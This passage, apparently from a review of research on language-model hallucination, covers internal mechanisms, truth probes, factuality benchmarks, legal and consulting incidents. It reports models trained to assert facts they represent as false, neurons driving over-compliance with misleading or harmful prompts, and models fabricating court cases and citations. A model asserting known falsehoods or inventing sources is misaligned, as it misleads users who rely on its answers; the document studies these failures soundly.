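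This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known people and answers, and these features suppressed the model's default of declining to answer. When the researchers inhibited the features enough, the model declined. It also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

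The network uses a name's familiarity as a substitute for checking whether it has learned the answer. This is reasonable, since a model that recognises a person usually has some information about them. But the same familiarity can permit an answer about the person's profession, which the model has learned, and one about their birthday, which it hasn't. DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai fit this pattern, although that is a different model and may have produced them for another reason.

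The account based on Claude 3.5 Haiku is also incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in Gemma's base model, and the same directions controlled refusals after post-training. The base model therefore already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Kalai and colleagues' statistical theory of hallucination suggests why it would not decline to answer when a name was unfamiliar, since a base model copies the confidence of the writers in its training data. Post-training seems to have connected the existing distinction to refusal.

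### Neurons that push a model to answer

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the opposite influence, one that makes models answer when they shouldn't. They studied single neurons, the small units that make up much of a network. They collected six open models' right and wrong answers to trivia questions, measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the answer, and trained a classifier to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Training penalized the classifier for using many neurons, so it kept fewer than one in a thousand.

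These neurons also helped detect made-up facts about things that don't exist, such as a manufacturer for the imaginary medicine "volor pri octacap". In Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier that used them classified 96.7% of such answers correctly, compared with 69.6% for one that used the same number of random neurons. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with 43.1% for the selected neurons and 50.6% for random ones.

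The researchers then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. Stronger activity generally made models more likely to accept a false premise, such as a question about cats' feathers, and to follow misleading text in the prompt. It also made them more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user expressed doubt, and to obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. If so, the model has an internal state that predicts hallucination, but that state reflects a tendency to satisfy the request and does not necessarily represent the answer as false.

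A replication supports the detection result more strongly than the causal one. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. For Gemma 3 4B, the selected neurons predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.81 on trivia, but only 0.63 on questions from web searches. Across the three sets, the method selected 22 neurons for this model, 19 of which had activity closely correlated with that of neurons it left out. When several neurons carry much the same information, the method keeps one more or less arbitrarily, so the selected neurons are not the only ones that carry the signal.

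Switching off the selected "hallucination neurons" reduced Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers reduced it to 48.2%, so less than half of this small drop was specific to the selected neurons. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, and a model that complied less often might decline some questions that it would otherwise have got right.

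### Reading truth from the network

Over-compliance and familiarity with a name are both different from the truth of a particular answer. To look for truth itself, researchers use probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal state. They collect a model's answers, label each one right or wrong, and record the state *h* at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

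p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. The test is whether the probe also works on questions that it did not see in training.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token it reads. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to probe is "Hartford", because changing that word would change whether the answer is right. Earlier work had mostly used the last token of the reply or of the question.

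The researchers compared the probe with a simpler measure that needs only the model's output, the lowest score the model gave to any token in the answer. The AUROC values for the two post-trained models were as follows.

| Questions | Mistral, output scores | Mistral, probe | Llama, output scores | Llama, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Whom a pronoun refers to | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
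| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

On the pronoun questions, the network held much information that was not reflected in the output scores. On trivia, which is closest to the usual kind of hallucination, the probe's advantage over the output scores was much smaller, only 0.04 for Llama.

The probe could also identify right answers that the model usually failed to give. Orgad and colleagues had each model answer the same question 30 times, then selected the answer that the probe scored highest. This helped little when the model was usually right. But when the model mostly repeated one wrong answer and only occasionally produced the right one, or gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often, selecting with the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The internal states therefore contained information favouring the right answer that the model's choice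 of words did not reflect. The method cannot help if the right answer never appears among the 30.

A probe trained on one task often worked poorly on another. Orgad and colleagues trained and tested probes on every pairing of ten datasets. Many probes scored above chance on unfamiliar tasks, but they rarely predicted correctness better than the model's output scores did. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that a model has several signals of correctness, each tied to a kind of task, rather than a single signal for truth.

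Even within one task, a probe may draw on more than one kind of evidence. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes between a signal that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and one that comes from the generated answer alone. Only the first can show whether the answer fits the question. The second might reflect little more than how plausible the answer looks, and hallucinations usually look plausible.

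Most probes also classify every statement as either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such probes cannot handle statements with no definite truth value, and that a third category is needed. For example, a probe trained only on true and false statements about real minerals must still label the claim that orrenite, an invented mineral, is harder than quartz as true or false, though nothing in its training determines which. A score of 0.5 would not solve the problem, because the probe would give the same score to a claim about a real mineral when the evidence was evenly balanced.

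Many hallucinations may be of this third kind. A model that has never learned a person's birthday may have no internal representation of "15 June" as true or false. In that case, a high score from a binary probe would not show that the model believed the date.

### Whether the answers agree in meaning

Researchers can also estimate a model's uncertainty without reading its internal states by repeating a question, as in Shanahan and colleagues' test for made-up answers. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, appeared in *Nature* in 2024. Cavus and colleagues describe it as an outside measure of uncertainty for detecting confabulations. The method groups answers by meaning, counting two answers as the same if each implies the other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups with the same formula as for tokens, using each group's share of the answers as its probability.

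Suppose a model gives the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". All three answers have the same meaning, so the semantic entropy is 0. The three birthdays DeepSeek gave for Kalai have different meanings, each with a share of one third, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers.

The measure doesn't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. If the model says that people use "10%", "about ten per cent" and "roughly a tenth" of their brains, the entropy is 0, as it was for Paris. It also doesn't distinguish a model that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong. Thirty answers that split 24 to 6 have an entropy of 0.50 whether the 24 are right or wrong.

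Errors of this kind are common enough that Orgad and colleagues give them their own category, defined as repeating the same wrong answer in at least half of 30 attempts. They also trained probes to recognise each pattern of answers from the model's internal state. The probes were good at recognising questions that produced many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90) but much worse at recognising repeated errors (0.59 to 0.67). The mistakes that semantic entropy misses are therefore also hard to identify from inside the network.

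### Stating what the network represents as false

A model that repeats a false statement could represent it as true, or represent it as false and state it anyway. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) created both conditions in *Knowingly Wrong*. They chose 12 recent facts that Qwen3.6-27B already knew and trained copies of the model to state a false version of each.

The researchers generated the training answers in two ways. For the "instructed-false" set, they told a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive-false" set, their instructions described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. They removed the instructions before training, so the trained copies saw only the questions and answers.

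Both kinds of training led the model to state the same falsehood. To find out what the network represented, the researchers used a truth probe and calculated

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s

where s is the spread of the probe's scores on unrelated text. A positive value means that the true version still scores higher. After immersive training the value was below zero for most of the facts, so the false version had overtaken the true one. Instructed training tended to leave more of the original belief in place.

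The more strongly a copy still represented the true version, the more often it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Immersive training produced fewer such answers than instructed training for 11 of the 12 facts. Two models can therefore make the same false statement while differing internally in a way that affects their other answers.

Hallucinations in ordinary use may include both falsehoods that a model represents as true and falsehoods that it could recognise as false. A model that names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host because its training data are out of date probably represents its answer as true. GPT-4 was closer to the second condition when it wrote that 13 × 745 is 9,677. A made-up birthday may fit neither condition. The models in *Knowingly Wrong* were specially trained to make false statements, so they cannot show how often either condition occurs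 naturally.

The study also shows that different measures of a model's beliefs can conflict. In a separate experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Afterwards, the probe was worse at separating those kinds of wrong answers from the truth, but the models still gave higher probabilities to the right options in multiple-choice questions.

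### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

The main objection to probes is that they may detect information that the network never uses. A probe also learns from labelled examples, and Cavus and colleagues cite a finding by Hewitt and Liang that probes can score highly even on tasks with random labels. To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and observe a change in the output, as Li and colleagues did with the self-index.

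Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, did this for factual errors in 13 open models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. They looked at the moment just before a model writes the first token of its answer. At that point the network gives every possible token *v* a score

z_v = h · W_v

where h is the final state and W_v is a fixed direction for that token. The right answer comes first only if its score is higher than that of its strongest rival. The researchers called a failure "readable" if the right token outscored up to eight other answers to the same type of question in the middle layers, but still lost at the end.

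A trained probe found apparent knowledge in the internal states of the eight models in the main analysis in 27% to 31% of failures. A control probe trained on random labels gave 10% to 15%, so some of this apparent knowledge was due to chance. Two other methods of reading the states gave broadly similar totals but often identified different failures, and all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16%.

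The researchers then removed the direction that made the right answer readable. This reduced the right answer's final score relative to its rival by 1.4 to 3.5 points, whereas removing a random direction of the same size changed it by less than 0.1. The later layers were therefore using the information, though not enough for the right answer to outscore its rival. Ruscio and Thompson caution that some of the records behind this test still need checking.

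Another experiment increased the final state's support for the right token to the level typical of the model's successful answers. In the eight main models, the right token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures. This may not show hidden knowledge, because the researchers had to know the right answer to make the change and may have supplied the information themselves. The change also worked at least as well on failures where nobody could read the right answer from the network beforehand.

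Better evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such pairs of answers for each of the eight models. They copied the internal state from the prompt that succeeded into the one that failed, about three quarters of the way through the network, and let the remaining layers run. The right first token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when they copied the state from a successful answer to a different question. The models had learned these facts, but the format of the prompt determined whether they reached the output. These errors resemble what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, which disappear under some other wording.

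After the researchers increased support for the correct first token, only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct. The model could start a name correctly and still complete it as a different person's name.

Unused knowledge therefore explains some hallucinations in these models, but probably not most of them. The trained probe found no trace of the right answer in about 70% of failures. It may have missed traces in a form it could not detect, but the models answered only 14% to 28% of the questions correctly, so they had probably never learned many of the facts. The proportion could be quite different in the leading commercial models, which are much larger and know far more.

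## Benchmarks of factuality and what their scores mean

Outsiders cannot probe the internals of the leading commercial models, so most evidence about how often those models hallucinate comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The scores look contradictory. In autumn 2026 one testing firm reported hallucination rates of 4% and 59% for two models released within weeks of each other, while researchers at Stanford found that the newest models rarely invent references. On another benchmark, published that February, a leading model had a hallucination rate of 60%.

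### What the main tests measure

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, is now mainly of historical interest. Its 817 questions target common misconceptions, and the larger models of the time tended to do worse on them, apparently because they had learned popular falsehoods better. The questions have been public for years, so later models have probably trained on them. They also concern falsehoods that people already repeat, so they don't measure how often a model invents new ones, such as a made-up birthday.

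SimpleQA, the short questions on which Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, measures what a model can recall. Each question has one short answer that should not change over time, and a grader marks the reply right, wrong or not attempted. The test has little left to measure once a model can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reaches 95.1%. About 3% of the reference answers are thought to be wrong, so even a perfect model would score about 97%. Google researchers later released SimpleQA Verified, which contains 1,000 of the original questions, after removing duplicates, balancing the topics and checking the answers against sources.

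Long answers need a different method because a paragraph can be partly right. FActScore, from 2023, splits a model-written biography into separate claims and checks each against Wikipedia. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" contains two claims, and a model that got only the city wrong would score 50%. LongFact applies the same idea to many more subjects. Its automated checker, SAFE, writes five Google queries in turn for each claim, reads the short extracts returned, and then decides whether they support the claim. A model can raise its share of supported claims by writing only a few safe ones, so such benchmarks usually also score how much the answer includes.

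On LongFact, the GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of about 1% even without web access. Fan and colleagues attribute this low rate to the benchmark's subjects, which are well documented online.

FACTS Grounding, from Google, tests faithfulness. The model receives a long document and a request, and automated judges check whether the document supports everything in the reply. Google has since made it one part of a larger suite. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these scores, among others:

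| Model | From a supplied document | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

When answering from memory, GPT-5 scores 21 points below Gemini, and Claude scores 46 below. With a document, GPT-5 scores slightly above Gemini, and Claude scores only 7 points below. Recall is evidently a poor guide to how well a model keeps to a text. Part of Claude's gap may come from declining to answer, which an accuracy score counts as failure.

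### Counting the questions a model declines

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests commercial models, launched in November 2025, separates declining from being wrong. The current version has 3,000 questions on business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The firm's page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three scores:

accuracy = right / all questions

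hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with no partly right answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55 | 40 | 5 | 55% | 40/45 = 89% | 15 |
| Model B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45% | 5/55 = 9% | 40 |

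Model A ranks first by accuracy but last by both of the other scores. Which model a user should prefer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, A is worth 55 − 40*k* and B is worth 45 − 5*k*, so B is better whenever *k* is above 10/35, or about 0.29.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. Model A gave wrong answers to 89% of those questions and abstained on the rest. The share of all its answers that were wrong is lower, at 42%, or 40 out of 95.

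Real models show the same reversal. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave a hallucination rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy at the time. "Max" and "high" are settings for how much reasoning a model does.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
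|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones. If *n* is the net score and *h* the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, then accuracy is (*n* + *h*)/(1 + *h*), which for Opus 5.5 is 0.98/1.5, or 65%. Among these four models, the more accurate ones have higher hallucination rates. Fable 5.1 gave about eleven times as many wrong answers as Argon, but they tie on the net score because it sets *k* at 1. Argon is the better choice for anyone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one.

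Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a much lower figure for Carbon on the same version of the test, without naming an effort setting. The figure almost certainly belongs to Argon, because Voss describes it as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. On the firm's own page, Argon has the lowest rate in that group and Carbon is second at 11%.

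In November, after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis measured the model's hallucination rate at 59% with maximum effort, up from 50% for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also ranks the new model second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The higher rate does not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra makes more mistakes, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. If a model went from 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 abstentions to 68 right, 19 wrong and 13 abstentions, it would make one mistake fewer, yet its hallucination rate would rise from 50% (20 of 40) to 59% (19 of 32).

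A low rate can be equally misleading, because a program that printed "I don't know" every time would score 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed on the earlier set of questions was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

That explanation doesn't fit Argon's result. Argon answered about half of the questions and got about 96% of those right. If it had abstained at random, it would have got about 96% of the other half right too had it answered them, but no model in the table comes near 96% overall. It must have declined mostly where it would have been wrong. Suppose, generously, that it could have matched Fable 5.1's 68% if forced to answer everything. It then withheld 20 of the 68 right answers it could have given per 100 questions, or 29%. Yona and colleagues' simulated model had to give up 52% of its right answers to reduce its errors to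 5%, so Argon seems to distinguish its knowledge from its guesses a good deal better than the models behind that simulation.

The rate can also change quickly. It fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A change that large between successive versions probably comes more from abstaining more often than from knowing more. Knowledge has grown too, with the best accuracy on the earlier questions rising from 57% in Artificial Analysis' April 2026 results to 67% by September. But the most accurate models still guess on at least half of the questions they don't know the answer to, so learning more facts has not by itself taught them to abstain.

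Kalai and colleagues complained that most benchmarks reward guessing, and Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this in its overall index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, a weight of 5%. Although accuracy has twice the weight, the hallucination rate is calculated over fewer questions, so each wrong answer changes it more. If Carbon attempted one more question in every hundred, a right answer would add about 0.09 points to its index score and a wrong one would subtract about 0.12. Guessing would therefore raise its score on average only when a guess had a better than 58% chance of being right.

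### Long conversations with citations

HalluHard resembles ordinary professional use more closely than a quiz does. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer code, and had a second language model play a user who asks two follow-up questions. They prompted the model under test to cite a source for every factual claim.

For the first three subjects, an automated judge extracts individual claims, searches the web, and opens the cited pages and PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim, and counts a failure on either as a hallucination. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but described the benchmark's questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change. Code seldom comes with citations, so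 for code the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and a single one fails the whole response.

| Hallucination rate | Legal | Research | Medical | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
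| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Web search helped a great deal with research and medicine, but it did nothing for GPT-5.2 on legal questions or for Claude on code. (The averages mix a share of claims with a share of whole responses, so they are only good for comparing models.)

Most failures were claims whose content the source didn't support. On the research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Part of the problem was that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs.

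The benchmark measures whether a model can back up what it writes under hard conditions. It is a weaker measure of how often the model is wrong in an ordinary chat, and a rate of 60% does not mean that three in five of Claude's statements were false. A true claim fails if the cited source doesn't contain it. Without web access, the model had to cite from memory, and half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

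On the legal questions, more reasoning helped GPT-5.2, though not steadily, and made little difference to Claude. GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high, while Claude's stayed near 45% at every setting. More effort also produced longer answers with more references, and each additional reference could be wrong.

### The decline of invented references

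Invented references were once the best-known symptom of hallucination. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models for *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), which retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did.

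Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A finding that models fake 55% of citations would expire at 11%, so the problem could persist after the finding expired. They also found that two related problems, invented software packages and hallucination in niche subjects, had weakened but not expired.

Their result seems to conflict with HalluHard, where Claude Opus 4.5 without search gave bad references for 38.6% of its research claims. Some of the difference is because the models Queen and Zou name are newer. The tasks also differ in how much choice they give the model. A model writing a literature review can pick works it remembers well, while one that must support a particular detail from an obscure paper has to find a source for that detail, and one asked for somebody's birthday has no choice at all.

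The statistical theory of hallucination fits this pattern fairly well. Kalai and colleagues suspected that models invented titles because they had learned poorly, so better models should stop doing it. The details inside a paper often appear nowhere else, and the theory predicts that models will keep getting such details wrong. Fan and colleagues give much the same explanation for why models make more errors about a paper's content than in references.

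This change makes false citations harder for readers to catch. They can easily find out with a search that a title is fake, but they have to read a real paper to find out that it doesn't contain the claim.

### Wrong keys, fallible judges and the choice of questions

Errors in the answer key matter most for the best models. Argon gave wrong answers to about 2% of the AA-Omniscience questions. If the key were wrong on 1% of the questions, up to half of Argon's recorded mistakes could be errors in the key.

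Automated judges are a larger source of error. To check theirs, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students assess ten responses containing more than 120 claims. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The judge agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, a difference of about seven claims, all from research questions.

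If the judge were wrong 12% of the time, equally in both directions, a model whose claims truly failed 24% of the time would have a measured failure rate of about 30%, and one whose claims truly failed 63% of the time would have a measured rate of about 60%. These errors would shrink the gap between models, so the real benefit of web search may be larger than reported.

Judges that rely on memory can fail more badly. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models detect invented citations. Many of the models wrongly flagged at least 59% of real papers from 2024 and 2025 as fake, a far higher share than for papers from 2021 to 2023, because they assumed that papers they didn't recognize did not exist. Their score for catching fakes also rose, because they were rejecting nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, whose training data extend later, did not show this increase in false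 flags.

Smaller projects have the same problem. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg tested whether frontier models would accept a user's correct memory of an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, and reports that the automated grading fabricated results about ten times.

Contamination can also inflate scores. Once questions are public, they can end up in training data, and a model may then have memorised the answers. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and in October 2026 it found a correlation of 0.991 between 86 models' net scores on the public and private sets. That figure alone would not rule out contamination, since every model might have gained equally from seeing the public questions. But the models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, which is more reassuring.

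The choice of questions probably affects the scores more than any of these faults. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, although no model had changed. The GPT-5 family's 1% on LongFact and GPT-5's 72% on HalluHard come from closely related models and can both be accurate. No single number can describe how often a model hallucinates, because the rate depends on the questions.

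### Which scores bear on the two distinctions

Accuracy on SimpleQA mainly measures how much a model knows. A model that always recognised when it didn't know an answer would still score badly if it knew little. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience comes closer to measuring whether a model can tell fact from fantasy, but it combines how well the model recognises its guesses with how willing it is to voice them. Testers could separate the two by running every model a second time with an instruction to answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did on SimpleQA. They would then know which questions each model could have got right and whether it had declined the others the first time.

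Fan and colleagues tested the distinction more directly. They asked models about obscure but real artworks and papers, and about made-up ones, using the same question templates and letting the models abstain. The models tended to abstain on the made-up items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. So they could to some extent tell newly invented things from rare real ones, which counts against the idea that models recognise fiction only when they have read that it is fiction. However, the made-up titles may have differed in style from real ones, and the experiment used only 50 questions of each kind.

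Together with *HALLMARK*, this suggests that models rely on whether a name appeared in their training data. An invented painting did not appear, so the model declines to answer. A local artist appeared rarely, which is enough to prompt an answer but not to supply a correct one. A real paper published after training did not appear either, so the model calls it fake. This rule works on benchmarks made of famous and invented things, but fails on the many real things that are obscure or too recent. It resembles the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name switched off the default of declining, and it has the same weakness when a model recognises the name but invents the answer.

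Checking whether a cited source supports a claim is the closest thing to a test of the distinction between self and other. If a model adds its own detail to a summary and attributes it to the document, that is source confusion. FACTS Grounding and HalluHard both penalise this, but they give the same penalty to a model that misread the document or couldn't open it. The *Seinfeld* test approaches the distinction differently. The user supplies the right answer, and the model only has to weigh it against its own recollection. Claude Opus 4.8 told the user they were wrong, attributed the story to a different character and invented a girlfriend named Gwen. The test covers only one episode of one programme, and the failure could be simple overconfidence.

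None of these benchmarks scores the mistake in the party example, where a model credits its own earlier guess to the user. HalluHard's conversations run over several turns, so the mistake could occur in them. In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own errors. But a model that gets a reference wrong once might well get it wrong again without drawing on its first reply. Later questions may also just be harder, and on code, where the follow-up questions became narrower, the rate fell.

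To find out why a model repeats a false reference, testers could take the existing conversations with one in the first reply and run the second turn three times: unchanged, with the reference deleted, and with it moved into the user's message. If the reference reappeared after being deleted, it would have come from the model's memory. If it led to more errors in the model's own reply than in the user's message, authorship would matter. Asking the model at the end who first mentioned the paper would measure source confusion directly.

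## Observations of systems in use

Courts, consultancies and hospitals have recorded what happens when people use language models for real work. Most of these records concern mistakes that somebody caught, so they leave out correct answers and unnoticed errors. Many also involve two separate failures, in which a model wrote something false and a person then relied on it without checking.

In the best-known cases, models fail to tell fact from fantasy, for example by citing court decisions that never existed. Other cases involve the distinction between self and other. Models have added their own material to documents they received and described actions they never took, and one model running an office shop lost track of what it was.

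### Court cases that never took place

In 2023 a New York law firm used ChatGPT to find precedents for an injury claim against the airline Avianca. The firm's filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included quotations from them. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the firm's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written the copies, which contained more false citations. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for the original error and partly for defending it.

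The model's second error resembles the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues produced in experiments. The model may have written the opinion because it treated its own citation as evidence that the case existed, or simply because somebody asked for the opinion. The court's account does not show which explanation is correct.

*Mata v. Avianca* is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at HEC Paris, has kept since April 2025. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, which he calls a judgment call. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and had 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The United States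 accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Charlotin says his American coverage is especially strong because court information is easier to get there, so the figure does not mean that Americans make this mistake more often.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first part of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

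Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions to the database. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if he assigns cases to quarters by decision date. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the whole database at 712 cases in the last days of 2025, so he must have added more than 200 older decisions since then, an increase of about a third. A similar increase would bring the third quarter of 2026 to about 500 and remove the decline, though he has probably already found many of the cases initially missing from that quarter.

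Nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI, so even a complete count of cases would not give an error rate. If the use of AI doubled while the rate of invented citations halved, the number of cases would stay the same. This may be why two people who follow the subject closely disagree about its importance. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that he wrongly expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

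The court records are also a poor guide to which models invent cases, because the model was not identified in most incidents up to mid-December 2025, according to Social Science Space. Paid specialist tools can hallucinate too. In a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research systems that retrieve real documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

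The records contain more information about the people who file these documents. Lee provisionally classifies 64% of the British entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, and 18% as involving lawyers. Some entries are only suspected cases, and Lee warns that the percentages do not compare error rates between the groups. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn reports that people without lawyers also make up most of the American cases, and points out that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer and so turn to free or cheap AI tools.

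Lawyers can check citations, which these litigants may have no practical way to do. According to AEI, a US appeals court held in 2026 that lawyers must verify what they cite "no matter the tools attorneys use". But warnings do not always work. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who already knew from a first mistake that the model could invent cases. The lawyer promised in a filing not to cite invented cases again, then cited another at the end of the next sentence.

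### Invented references in papers and reports

An audit of scientific papers comes closer to measuring a rate. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. That is 0.13% of the references in the audit, but the audit also covered earlier years, so the share for 2025 was higher.

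This rate applies to papers and can't be treated as a rate for models, because people write many references without AI and careful authors remove false ones before anyone else sees them. Yin found invented references especially often in papers by small and early-career teams. These teams may use AI more or check it less, and the audit data can't show which. The invented references also disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent, as would be expected if models fill gaps with likely names.

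Invented references have also appeared in government reports. The Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000 for a report on the welfare system, which it published in July 2025. The report contained three references to nonexistent academic works and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. A corrected version removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes. Newsday (2025) reports that the case became public after Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, pointed out the problems.

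Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and it refunded part of the fee. According to Fortune (2025), the firm maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings. If that is true, the invented sources never supported those findings, and somebody added them for show. In that case, the model presented fiction as fact, and the firm made the separate error of claiming that its conclusions rested on sources it had not read.

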